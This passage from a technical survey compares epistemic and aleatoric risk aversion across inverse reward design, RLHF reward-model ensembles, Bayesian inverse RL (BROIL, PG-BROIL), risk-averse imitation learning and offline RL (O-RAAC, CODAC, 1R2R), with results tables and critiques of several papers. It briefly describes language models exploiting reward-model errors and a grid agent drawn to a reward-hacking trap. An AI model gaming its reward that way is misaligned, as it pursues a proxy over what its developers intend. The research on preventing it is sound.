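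The cautious planners chose routes whose rewards varied less across the posterior, but those routes earned much less true reward while the agent was uncertain. The planner that subtracted the variance once had the best combination of certainty and reward. Liampas calls the extreme case "blindness to success", in which the agent ignores its goal and stays where it is certain of the reward. With a coefficient of 100, the agent would prefer a certain loss of 5, which scores −5, to an action with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, which scores −95.

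Queries reduced this loss of reward by removing the uncertainty. The earlier method came close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 queries on its single map, but never fully identified the true reward. RBAIRD identified it after 30 answers with five maps and five queries per batch. It needed 15 answers with many small batches, and 10 when a single query covered ten maps. The cautious planner's lost reward fell abruptly when the average-reward planner became optimal. Little uncertainty remained from then on, and the two planners earned similar rewards.

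In another experiment, each batch of maps introduced new features, just as Lavaland introduces lava. RBAIRD needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance. While the agent was very uncertain, the cautious planner's routes had almost half the variance of the average-reward planner's.

Two features of the evaluation weaken the case for caution. First, the cautious planners were built to reduce variance across the posterior, and Liampas did not count disasters, such as contacts with lava. The results therefore show how much caution lowered average reward, but not how much harm it prevented. Second, a program that knew the true reward answered the queries. A person would have to judge each candidate by its behaviour on the map and would probably make more mistakes.

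### Disagreement among reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for these preferences, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. To limit this, developers penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour.

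Another safeguard is to train an ensemble of reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

combined score = −β log E[exp(−*r*/β)]

Here *r* is the score from a randomly chosen member, and a smaller β means more caution. The formula is the entropic risk measure with β inverted. A very large β gives the average score, and a β close to zero gives the lowest. For moderate caution, the result is close to the average score minus 1/(2β) times the variance, and exactly equal to it if the scores are normally distributed.

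The approximation can be too cautious. Suppose eight members score a response at 4 and two score it at 0. At β = 1, the formula gives 1.5 and the approximation gives 1.8. At β = 0.25, the formula gives 0.4, but the approximation gives about −2.5, which is lower than any member's score. The paper is theoretical and includes no training experiments.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and found that they gave the same response quite different scores. The researchers then penalised a language model more for departing from its original behaviour where the scores varied more. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with this varying penalty and 80 with a uniform one, and judged them all with a larger reward model. The average scores were statistically indistinguishable,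 at 0.34 and 0.31, but the varying penalty reduced the variance between copies from 0.076 to 0.012 and the share that did worse than the original model from 29% to 5%.

They also used the rule with a different kind of uncertainty. Other language models gave each text an interval of scores to represent how much a diverse population would disagree about its aesthetic value. More data would not remove this disagreement, so it is closer to aleatoric uncertainty. The rule again reduced the variance between copies by a factor of 2.5 to 9. These tests used different language models from the ensemble test, so comparing the two does not show which kind of caution works better.

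The strength of the new rule may explain part of both results. The uniform penalty has a weight of 1, while the new rule uses the variance as the weight. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the new rule can keep a model much closer to its original behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues do not compare it with an equally strong uniform penalty.

Some reward models estimate both kinds of uncertainty. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained models that output a mean and a variance for each score. They treated the variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement among three such models as epistemic, and used both to filter out unreliable scores.

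*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single model that outputs a distribution of scores. Its uncertainty measure is the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of other responses. This measure rose as the researchers reversed more of the preference labels, until half were reversed. Beyond that point it fell, because the labels became more consistent again, now in favor of the reversed preference. The measure was also higher for unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text. It therefore responds to both noisy labels and missing knowledge, so penalizing it is closest to pooled aversion.

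A language model trained with this penalty kept improving for longer than one trained with an ordinary reward model, which reached its highest win rate at around step 600. It also reached a higher peak than models trained with ensembles of five reward models, including ensembles that used the lowest score or subtracted the variance. This does not establish that pooled aversion is better than epistemic aversion. The ensembles disagreed about as much on familiar material as on unfamiliar material, so penalizing their disagreement may have had little to do with missing knowledge.

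Hahami and colleagues point out that a language model's transitions are deterministic, since each new word is added to the text. The remaining variation in outcomes comes from the model's random choice of words. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to the scores from one existing reward model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR across the responses to each prompt, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the original model.

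With the usual penalty, this kind of caution would not change the optimal policy. Suppose two responses score 1 and 0, the original model gives them equal probability, and the penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The risk-neutral optimum gives the better response a probability of 0.73. Both responses are then worth 0.62 after the penalty, so neither is worse than the average and CVaR has the same optimum. This is an inference from the standard formula, and training that stops short of the optimum could still produce different models. Neither Banerjee and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues included a model trained with CVaR over its responses, so their results cannot be used to compare such a model with one averse to disagreement.

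The experiment closest to a four-way comparison uses a small grid instead of a language model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) placed a trap on the grid that gave a tempting observed reward but lowered the true return. The agent divided each action's estimated value by a factor that grew with uncertainty. This uncertainty came from disagreement among five value estimates and from the spread of ratings by three simulated annotators.

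| Uncertainty that lowers the value | Trap hits |
|---|---|
| None | 16.2 |
| Annotator spread only | 9 |
| Disagreement among value estimates only | 4 |
| Both | 0 |

Each source changed the policy and the combination worked best, but the experiment does not isolate aleatoric aversion. Singha calls the annotator spread aleatoric, but it measures disagreement about the reward, not variation in an agent's returns. The simulation also made one annotator rate traps erratically and another find them mildly appealing, so the spread identified the traps by design. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Singha defines the alignment gap as the difference between observed and true returns, and gives averages of 9.1 and −4.0 for the full agent. Those averages imply a gap of at least 13.1, but the paper reports 3.2.

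## Imitation learning with an uncertain reward

The Lavaland robot started from a reward written by its designer. In imitation learning, the agent must work out how to act from an expert's demonstrations alone. Some imitation methods are cautious about what the demonstrations leave uncertain, while others are cautious about runs that go badly by chance.

### Why demonstrations leave several rewards possible

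Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains the expert's choices. The reward function stays uncertain because several can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations, and because in practice the agent sees only a few demonstrations (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Suppose white cells cost 1 each, and an expert walks to an exit over six of them instead of taking a shortcut over two red and two white cells. The expert evidently dislikes red, but the choice makes sense whether a red cell costs 4 or 10.

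Bayesian IRL calculates a posterior over such candidates. It assumes that the expert usually, but not always, picks good actions:

P(action *a* in state *s* | *w*) = exp(β × *Q*(*w*, *s*, *a*)) / sum over every action *b* of exp(β × *Q*(*w*, *s*, *b*))

Here *w* is a candidate reward, and *Q* is the expected return under *w* of taking the action and then acting optimally. A higher β means a more reliable expert. Combining these probabilities with a prior, as in inverse reward design, gives the posterior.

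If we treat the choice of route in the example as a single action and set β to 1, the expert's route has probability 0.12 if red cells cost 1, 0.98 if they cost 4 and almost 1 if they cost 10. With equal prior probabilities, the three costs have posterior probabilities of 0.057, 0.467 and 0.476. The demonstration therefore makes a cost of 1 unlikely but barely helps distinguish 4 from 10.

### The BROIL objective

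Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a planner, BROIL, that trades average performance against this uncertainty. They argue that the right balance depends on the task. A car that meets a strange object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a strange floor pattern has less to fear. BROIL scores a policy π as follows:

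score(π) = λ × average over *w* of *V*(*w*, π) + (1 − λ) × CVaR over *w* of *V*(*w*, π)

*V*(*w*, π) is the policy's expected return under *w*. The first term averages this return over the posterior, and the second averages it over the worst fraction of candidates. The planner is risk-neutral when λ = 1 and optimizes only the second term when λ = 0.

Suppose the agent in the example starts somewhere the expert never went. A shortcut crosses one red and one white cell, and a detour crosses eight white cells. The detour always returns −8. The shortcut returns −2, −5 or −11, depending on the cost of red, with a posterior average of about −7.7. A risk-neutral planner therefore takes the shortcut. If CVaR covers the worst 5% of candidates, the shortcut's CVaR is −11, and BROIL takes the detour unless λ is above about 0.9.

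BROIL's caution is purely epistemic, because it measures the tail of *V*, which is already an average over chance outcomes. Such a planner may even choose to randomize. In the earlier example, action U returns 2 under one model and 20 under the other, and W does the reverse. Choosing between them with a coin flip has an expected return of 11 under both models, so an epistemic-averse agent prefers it to U, W, N or the safe 8. An aleatoric-averse agent at α = 0.5 scores the same coin flip at 2.

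### Measuring regret against the demonstrator

A second version of BROIL replaces *V*(*w*, π) with what Brown and colleagues call baseline regret, which is the agent's expected return minus the demonstrator's, both measured by *w*. The demonstrator's return provides the reference point that worst-case planning in Lavaland needed, since any amount that a candidate reward adds equally to both returns cancels out.

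The change can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the penalty for crossing each white cell is 1 under candidate A and 5 under candidate B, and the penalty for each red cell is 8 under A and 6 under B. The demonstrator crossed four white cells. The agent can cross either two red cells or five white ones.

| Route | Return under A | Return under B | Relative to demonstrator, A | Relative to demonstrator, B |
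|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red cells | −16 | −12 | −12 | +8 |
| Five white cells | −5 | −25 | −1 | −5 |

An agent that guards against the worst return takes the red route, because its worst return is −16, compared with −25 for the white route. An agent that guards against the worst shortfall relative to the demonstrator takes the white route. If white cells carry a large penalty, the demonstrator incurred it too, so the white route does not fall far short of the demonstrator's return under candidate B.

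### BROIL in two small tasks

The first test had no demonstrations. A factory machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. The costs are uncertain. Under the agent's prior, doing nothing has a low average cost, but the cost distribution has a tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and applied CVaR to the worst 1%.

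With λ = 1, the agent never replaced parts. As λ fell, it became more likely to replace them. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third, which is the kind of hedging by randomness described above. The cautious policies had a much better tail and only slightly lower expected return. Every agent used the same sampled rewards, so caution about the reward must have caused the change of policy.

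The second test used a grid of red and white cells with unknown costs and an exit in one corner. The single demonstration kept to white cells and did not show what to do in the top right of the grid, where the quickest way out crosses red. The planners used 2,000 samples from the posterior and the worst 5% of candidates.

At λ = 1, the agent took the shortcut through the red cells. The regret version avoided red cells completely at λ = 0 and less strictly as λ rose. The version without a baseline crossed one red cell on the far right even at λ = 0. Some plausible rewards penalized white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, so a long detour through white cells was also risky.

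Brown and colleagues compared these policies with two earlier methods. Linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL) optimizes for the worst reward function within a fixed range, however badly that function fits the demonstration. Its policy avoided red cells, but LPAL is also designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, which made the policy highly random and sometimes slow to reach the exit. Maximum entropy IRL, which is risk-neutral, also matches those frequencies. Its policy sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL's regret version performed better than either method, both on average and in the tail.

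The researchers judged all the methods on the posterior that BROIL had optimised, not on a true reward, which gave BROIL an advantage. LPAL and maximum entropy IRL also differ from BROIL in more than their degree of risk aversion. Comparing BROIL at different values of λ therefore shows the effect of risk aversion more clearly. Neither task included an agent averse to aleatoric risk, and movement on the grid was deterministic, so such an agent would have had little risk to avoid there.

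### Extending BROIL to continuous control

The original BROIL solves a linear program that lists every state and needs a known transition model. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. The agent runs its current policy several times and scores every run under every candidate reward. It averages the scores for each candidate, finds the worst fraction of candidates (the tail), and adjusts the policy, giving those candidates extra weight. With λ = 0.8 and a tail of 5%, a candidate in the tail has a weight of 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8 times its probability, and any other has a weight of 0.8 times its probability. The agent again averages over runs before finding the tail, so its risk aversion is still epistemic.

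Three tests started from a prior over rewards:

- In CartPole, the agent moves a cart that balances a pole. The left of the track had the higher expected reward but a worse worst case, and the middle was safe under every candidate.
- In Pointmass, a robot steers towards a goal past grey regions of uncertain value. A grey region is worth +5 on average, but with probability 0.05 it is worth −500.
- In Reacher, a robot arm moves towards a target near a red region that probably gives a bonus but may carry a penalty.

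As λ fell in CartPole and Pointmass, the tail over rewards generally improved and the expected return dropped. The Pointmass robot drove straight through the grey at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45 and took a longer path around almost all of it at low λ. The arm entered the red region in fewer runs as λ fell. In Pointmass, the most cautious agent (λ = 0) did worse than the one with λ = 0.2 on both measures, which Javed and colleagues attribute to unstable training when the agent concentrates too much on the tail. Replacing CVaR with the entropic risk measure gave similar results, except that the most cautious robots clipped the edge of the grey instead of avoiding it.

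### Guarding the tail of one cost function

Another line of work protects an imitator from bad runs. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method that trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the agent's actions from the expert's, and the agent's policy learns to produce actions that the discriminator can't tell apart from the expert's. The discriminator's output serves as a cost that is high when the agent behaves unlike the expert.

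Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) found that GAIL agents often had more runs with very high costs than the experts they copied. Their method, RAIL (risk-averse imitation learning), adds a penalty to GAIL's objective: a constant times the CVaR of the total cost of a run. The CVaR is computed over runs under one cost function, so the added caution is aleatoric. GAIL's discriminator is already trained to find the cost function under which the agent does worst compared with the expert, so GAIL itself is not neutral about the reward. Comparing RAIL with GAIL therefore measures the effect of adding aleatoric aversion to a method that already guards against unfavorable cost functions.

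The tests used five simulated robots. This table gives the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, measured by each task's true cost function. Lower values are better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

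RAIL did better than GAIL on the worst tenth of runs in every task. However, each figure comes from 50 runs, so the worst tenth is only five runs, and Santara and colleagues report no error margins.

In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) used the same implementation of GAIL but did not find such bad tails. They also point out that these simulators are deterministic, so the only randomness came from the policies' own choice of actions. Such variation is aleatoric by the definitions used here, but an agent can reduce it by acting more consistently, without avoiding any hazard. Lacotte and colleagues also considered RAIL's published formula for one training gradient incorrect, and corrected it in their own version.

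Lacotte and colleagues' alternative, RS-GAIL, aims for the lowest expected cost among policies whose CVaR is no worse than the expert's. It compares the agent's tail with the expert's tail, whereas RAIL compares the agent's tail with the expert's average behaviour. They prove that matching the expert's average behaviour is not enough to match its CVaR. If the agent's and the expert's visits to states and actions differ by up to δ on a standard measure of distance, their CVaRs can differ by δ/α or more, which is at least 10δ for the worst tenth of runs.

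The experiments used four tasks with added noise. In CartPole, a push in one direction had a 20% chance of having a random strength, from zero to eight times the intended force. In Pendulum, the motor sometimes turned harder than intended, and in Hopper and Walker the costs were noisy. The next table gives the average cost of the worst 30% of runs over ten training seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

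| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

The clearest result is in CartPole, where RS-GAIL improved the tail by 99 compared with GAIL but the average by only 23, so its runs became more even as well as better. In the other three tasks, the intervals for RAIL and RS-GAIL overlap, and RAIL was slightly ahead in Hopper on the combined score that the researchers set out to improve. RS-GAIL's lead grew in most tasks when they kept only the ten best of the last hundred policies, but they chose those ten separately for each measure, which makes every method look better than it is.

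Both papers report the agents' costs but don't describe their behavior. Perhaps the cautious CartPole agent acted so that it would need fewer pushes in the noisy direction, but that is a guess based on the setup.

### RAIL and BROIL on the same tasks

Javed and colleagues tested both kinds of method on three tasks. In TrashBot, a robot had to learn to pick up rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey border. It learned from three pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair labelled. In a second version of Reacher, the demonstrations never came near the uncertain region, but in testing that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The third task was the Atari game Boxing.

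Bayesian REX is an especially useful comparison because it is the risk-neutral counterpart of PG-BROIL. Both use the posterior over rewards that Bayesian REX infers from ranked demonstrations, but Bayesian REX maximises the average reward. The table gives averages per run.

| Agent | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Steps in uncertain region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
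| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The first two columns of numbers are for TrashBot and the last two are for Reacher. In Boxing, PG-BROIL beat its opponent by 23.9 hits on average, and none of the five other agents had an average margin above 1.7.

The Reacher result resembles Lavaland. The posterior weight for the uncertain region ran from −1 to +1 with a positive average, so Bayesian REX often entered the region and PG-BROIL stayed out. In TrashBot, epistemic risk aversion made the robot do more. The average reward gave about as much weight to being in the white area as to collecting rubbish, so a robot could score well under it by idling there. But some plausible rewards gave the white area a negative weight, which made collecting rubbish less risky than idling.

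Javed and colleagues attribute RAIL's poor results to its focus on aleatoric risk under a single reward, but their experiment cannot establish this. RAIL received only the better demonstration from each pair, without the rankings, and had to learn its cost from raw behaviour, while PG-BROIL's rewards used two or three well-chosen features. GAIL had the same disadvantages and also did badly, although it has no CVaR penalty. Movement in TrashBot was also deterministic, so there was little randomness for RAIL to guard against apart from the position of new rubbish.

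PG-BROIL's advantage is also less certain for avoiding the border than for collecting rubbish. The researchers report TrashBot results for the best value of λ they tried. In a separate set of runs, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of rubbish but spent 2.0 steps in the grey border, while a GAIL agent with 82 times as much training collected 3.3 pieces and spent 0.35 steps there.

A fair test would give an aleatoric-averse agent the same posterior as PG-BROIL. None of these studies includes one.

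### Where the two kinds of imitator would part

The Pointmass task could support such a test, because random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 disturbs the robot's movement. The following calculation is a simplified inference from that setup. It assumes that the value of a grey region counts once per visit, that the extra distance needed to avoid the region completely carries a penalty of 20, and that CVaR covers the worst 4%, the fraction Javed and colleagues used.

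In the original experiment, the grey region is worth +5 on average but −500 with probability 0.05. A robot that drives through the middle enters the region regardless of the noise, so the crossing carries no aleatoric risk. An aleatoric-averse robot therefore values the crossing at +5 and drives through. An epistemic-averse robot judges the crossing by the worst 4% of candidate rewards, which all give −500, so it takes the detour.

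Now suppose someone tells the robot that entering a grey region definitely means a loss of 500. The robot can still take a fairly direct path that passes 0.1 from the edge, where one disturbance has a 2.3% chance of pushing it in. The expected loss is about 11. An epistemic-averse robot is no longer uncertain about the reward, so it accepts this loss to avoid losing 20 on a detour. An aleatoric-averse robot judges the path by its worst 4% of runs. More than half of these end in the grey, and their average loss is about 284, so it takes the detour.

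| Robot | Uncertain grey: drive through | Uncertain grey: detour | Known grey: pass close | Known grey: detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric-averse | +5 | −20 | −284 | −20 |
| Epistemic-averse | −500 | −20 | −11 | −20 |

The two robots make opposite choices in both versions. A robot with pooled aversion would take both detours.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Both lines of work have continued. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draw on research into CVaR and other measures of risk in returns. *UF-RNN* (2025) reports that the field still lacks unified methods for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty when demonstrations are scarce.

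*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) deals with epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics instead of the reward. A simulated drone learned to copy an expert's circular flight. When the researchers added unmodelled disturbances, the standard policy drifted off the circle, but a robust controller kept the drone closer to it. Only the version with an added safety component left the circle to avoid an unsafe region.

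The closest successor to BROIL is the method of Bajgar and colleagues, QVIRL, which addresses a bottleneck that Brown's team had identified. Standard Bayesian IRL has to solve a new planning problem for every reward it considers. QVIRL first learns a distribution over *Q*, the expected return of each action, and then recovers the reward by subtraction:

reward = *Q* of this action − γ × (average over next states of the best *Q* available there)

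This takes one step, whereas going from a reward to *Q* requires planning. Bajgar and colleagues applied QVIRL to grids, a lunar lander, simulated highway driving and two Atari games. It is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. They also used its posterior to derive risk-sensitive policies.

Caution based on that posterior would again be epistemic, because *Q* is an average over chance outcomes. The demonstrations could not support aleatoric caution under this model, which assumes that the expert responds only to expected rewards. An expert who avoids a noisy reward therefore looks the same as one who expects that reward to be lower.

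## Offline reinforcement learning: what changes when one kind of caution is removed

Unlike demonstrations, the records in offline reinforcement learning include rewards, so an agent can learn from them both an action's average reward and how much its results vary. But the agent cannot collect more records, and some actions rarely appear in the ones it has. Three methods published between 2021 and 2023 protect an agent against both noise and gaps in the data, and were also tested with one of the two protections removed.

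### Why a fixed dataset calls for both

An agent that learns by acting finds out that it has overrated an action when it tries it and gets a poor result. An offline agent never gets this correction, and it tends to pick the actions it has overrated. Suppose ten actions missing from the records are each worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent will choose the action with the highest estimate, which will average about 1.5. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, note that random errors alone produce this bias, and that it favours the actions with the least certain estimates.

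The errors also add up from state to state, like the shortfalls in Wang and Zhou's theorem, because most methods estimate each state's value from the value of the next state.

An agent can limit these errors by staying close to the recorded actions, but this doesn't reduce the risk from noise. If the records come from a driver who speeds and occasionally gets fined, an agent that stays close to that driver's actions will get fined about as often.

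### O-RAAC: imitation plus CVaR

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent, O-RAAC, a separate safeguard for each problem. One network, the critic, estimates quantiles of the return from each action. An imitation network proposes an action similar to the recorded ones. A third network then adjusts the proposal to raise its CVaR at α = 0.1, as predicted by the critic:

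action = proposal + λ × adjustment

At λ = 0 the agent only imitates the recorded actions, and as λ approaches 1 it can move far from them. Both extremes gave poor results, and the best values lay between 0.05 and 0.5.

The CVaR part is aleatoric aversion. The imitation part has the same purpose as epistemic aversion but does not meet the definition, because the agent does not compare candidate models. The imitation part limits the adjustment by the same factor in every state, however well the data cover it.

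Armengol Urpí and colleagues first tested the CVaR part alone, with an agent called RAAC that could gather its own data. The agent had to drive a car to a goal as fast as possible. It lost 10 points per step, earned 370 for reaching the goal, and had a 20% chance of losing another 25 on each step above the speed limit. RAAC never broke the limit and arrived in 33 steps, with a return of 48.0 both on average and in the worst tenth of runs. A risk-neutral agent accelerated all the way, spent 13 of its 24 steps above the limit, and scored 79.8 on average but 15.6 in the worst tenth.

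Another agent, WCPG, was also designed to maximise CVaR but assumed that returns follow a normal distribution. It underestimated the risk and drove just like the risk-neutral agent.

The offline tests used D4RL, a public collection of records from simulated robots. "Medium" datasets come from a half-trained policy and "expert" ones from a fully trained policy. The simulations are deterministic, so the researchers added random penalties. HalfCheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a set speed. Walker had the same chance of losing 30 points when it tilted too far, and Hopper of losing 50. Most of the records lay in these risky ranges, so the agents had plenty of data about them.

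The table gives the average return in the worst tenth of runs. O-D4PG is the risk-neutral version of O-RAAC and keeps the imitation part, while RAAC keeps only the CVaR part.

| Dataset | O-RAAC | O-D4PG | RAAC | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 214 | 66 | −55 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 595 | 556 | 3 | 260 |
| Walker, medium | 751 | 31 | 55 | −84 |
| Walker, expert | 1,172 | 773 | 54 | 345 |
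| Hopper, medium | 1,416 | 1,008 | 71 | 727 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 | 606 | 474 | 774 |

Removing imitation hurt performance more than removing risk aversion on every dataset except Walker medium, where both reduced versions failed. Armengol Urpí and colleagues argue that maximising CVaR also guards against a mismatch between the data and the world, because it is equivalent to planning against an adversary who makes bad outcomes more likely. RAAC had this protection, but its performance still collapsed, probably because the adversary can only reweight outcomes that the critic already predicts. Like the driver with crash-free records in the experiment by Löhr and colleagues, RAAC had no protection against dangers missing from its predictions.

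The effect of risk aversion is clearest on HalfCheetah medium. O-RAAC shifted its speeds towards the range without penalties, while O-D4PG kept roughly to the speeds in the data. The shift raised the worst tenth from 66 to 214 and lowered the average only slightly, from 341 to 331. On HalfCheetah expert, both agents slowed down. The expected penalty of 7 points per step apparently led even the risk-neutral agent to leave the risky range. The difference between the two agents' results, 595 and 556, is far smaller than the variation between training runs.

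On the other five datasets, O-RAAC did better than O-D4PG both on average and in the tail. On Walker medium, for example, it averaged 1,282 against 308. An accurate risk-neutral agent would have at least as high an average as any other agent, so O-D4PG must have failed to maximize the average, which was its objective. Part of O-RAAC's advantage therefore came from avoiding errors rather than from weighing luck differently. O-D4PG made such an error on Hopper expert, where it left the risky range of angles but overshot into a region with too little data for reliable estimates.

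There is no comparison with an offline agent that has neither safeguard, so we cannot tell whether CVaR helps or harms an agent that has no protection against unfamiliar actions.

### CODAC: lower estimates for rare actions

Ma and colleagues wanted an agent that could improve on poor data instead of staying close to it. Their method, CODAC, lowers the estimated return of actions that the agent favours but the records rarely contain. In the theoretical version, the size of the reduction depends on a weight:

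weight of action *a* = (μ(*a*) − *b*(*a*)) / *b*(*a*)

Here μ(*a*) is the probability that the agent picks action *a* in a given state, and *b*(*a*) is that action's share of the records for that state. Suppose the agent picks each of two actions half the time, but one makes up 5% of the records and the other 95%. The weight is 9 for the rare action and about −0.5 for the common one, so the rare action's estimate drops sharply and the common one's rises slightly.

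The reduction is the same for every quantile of the return. If an action's quantiles are 2, 6 and 10 and the reduction is 3, they become −1, 3 and 7. The average and the CVaR both fall by 3, and the spread stays the same. Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough reduction puts every estimated quantile below the true one with high probability. The required reduction shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, the same rate at which Wang and Zhou found that epistemic pessimism fades.

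Both versions of CODAC penalise unfamiliar actions in the same way, but CODAC-N maximises the average return and CODAC-C maximises the CVaR at α = 0.1. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of adding aleatoric risk aversion to an agent that already has this penalty.

In two navigation tasks, a robot had to reach a goal quickly, and crossing a red circle on the way carried a small chance of a large negative reward. One robot was a simple moving point and the other a four-legged "ant". The records came from a risk-neutral agent that often crossed the circle while learning. The table compares both versions with O-RAAC and with CQL, an earlier risk-neutral method that applies a similar penalty to average returns. Steps in the circle are totals over 100 test runs.

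| Agent | Point: average | Point: worst tenth | Point: steps in circle | Ant: average | Ant: worst tenth | Ant: steps in circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC-C | −6.1 | −14.7 | 0 | −456 | −687 | 348 |
| CODAC-N | −8.6 | −52.0 | 108 | −433 | −847 | 936 |
| O-RAAC | −10.7 | −64.1 | 139 | −788 | −1,247 | 1,196 |
| CQL | −7.5 | −43.4 | 93 | −968 | −1,887 | 1,854 |

CODAC-C learned to steer the point robot around the circle, and every other agent drove through it. With the ant, CODAC-C spent about a third as many steps in the circle as CODAC-N and gave up a little average return for a better tail, as we would expect from aleatoric aversion. The point robot's detour is less clearly a result of aleatoric aversion, because CODAC-C also had the better average return there, so an accurate risk-neutral agent would have gone around too. When discussing CQL, Ma and colleagues suggest that the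 average depends heavily on rare bad outcomes that the training data may lack. The same problem could explain CODAC-N's route.

O-RAAC also maximises CVaR, yet it crossed the circle more than CODAC-N did. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its imitation component, which kept it close to records from a risk-neutral agent. Imitation, O-RAAC's safeguard against unfamiliar actions, thus seems to have kept it on the noisy route. It also did not prevent large errors. On mixed-quality records from a walking robot, O-RAAC predicted a return of about 770,000 but got 118, while CODAC predicted 98 and got 127.

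On D4RL tasks with random penalties, CODAC-C and CODAC-N often performed similarly. The next table gives results for the worst tenth of runs. "Mixed" datasets contain all the data collected while training a medium policy.

| Dataset | CODAC-C | CODAC-N |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | −27 | −41 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 239 | 149 |
| Hopper, medium | 976 | 953 |
| Hopper, mixed | 1,450 | 1,458 |
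| Walker, medium | 902 | 1,159 |
| Walker, mixed | 261 | 106 |

Ma and colleagues think that policies that do well on average on these datasets also tend to do well in the tail, so both objectives lead to similar behaviour. They also found that training on CVaR could be unstable, perhaps because estimates based on a tenth of the outcomes vary more. This instability may be why the risk-averse version did worse on Walker medium.

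Removing the penalty on rare actions had a much larger effect. On three datasets that combine medium and expert records, scores fell from 94 to 12, from 112 to 26 and from 111 to 6, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Those tests measured average return on the original robots, without random penalties. Ma and colleagues did not report results for an agent with the CVaR objective but no penalty on rare actions, so CODAC's results cannot show how aleatoric aversion performs alone.

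### 1R2R: one penalty for both

Rigter and colleagues replaced the two safeguards with a single one. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains seven neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and keeps the best five. Each network outputs a normal distribution. The agent then generates synthetic experience as follows:

1. It starts from a recorded state and picks an action.
2. It draws ten possible next states from the five networks.
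3. It ranks them by estimated value, discards the best and picks one of the rest at random.
4. It stores the result, and in some settings continues for up to five steps.

With α = 0.5, the agent discards the best five of the ten states, and with α = 0.9 only the best one. The effect of even a mild setting accumulates because the agent repeats the selection at each step. At α = 0.5, every step of a five-step synthetic run leads to a state from the worse half, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The agent trains on equal amounts of real and synthetic experience.

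The selection penalises disagreement between the networks and predicted noise alike, which is the pooled aversion described earlier.

Two ablations each remove one kind of caution. The first uses a single network instead of an ensemble, which leaves no disagreement to penalise, so the agent is averse only to aleatoric risk. The second keeps the ensemble but picks among all ten candidates, which makes the agent risk-neutral.

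No version of 1R2R is averse only to epistemic uncertainty. The nearest substitute in the experiments is RAMBO, an algorithm by the same researchers. It trains its model to make pessimistic predictions about actions outside the data, then maximises expected return. Rigter classes it as a method that guards against epistemic uncertainty. RAMBO also differs from 1R2R in other ways, so it gives only a rough idea of how such a version would behave.

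### Currency exchange and HIV treatment

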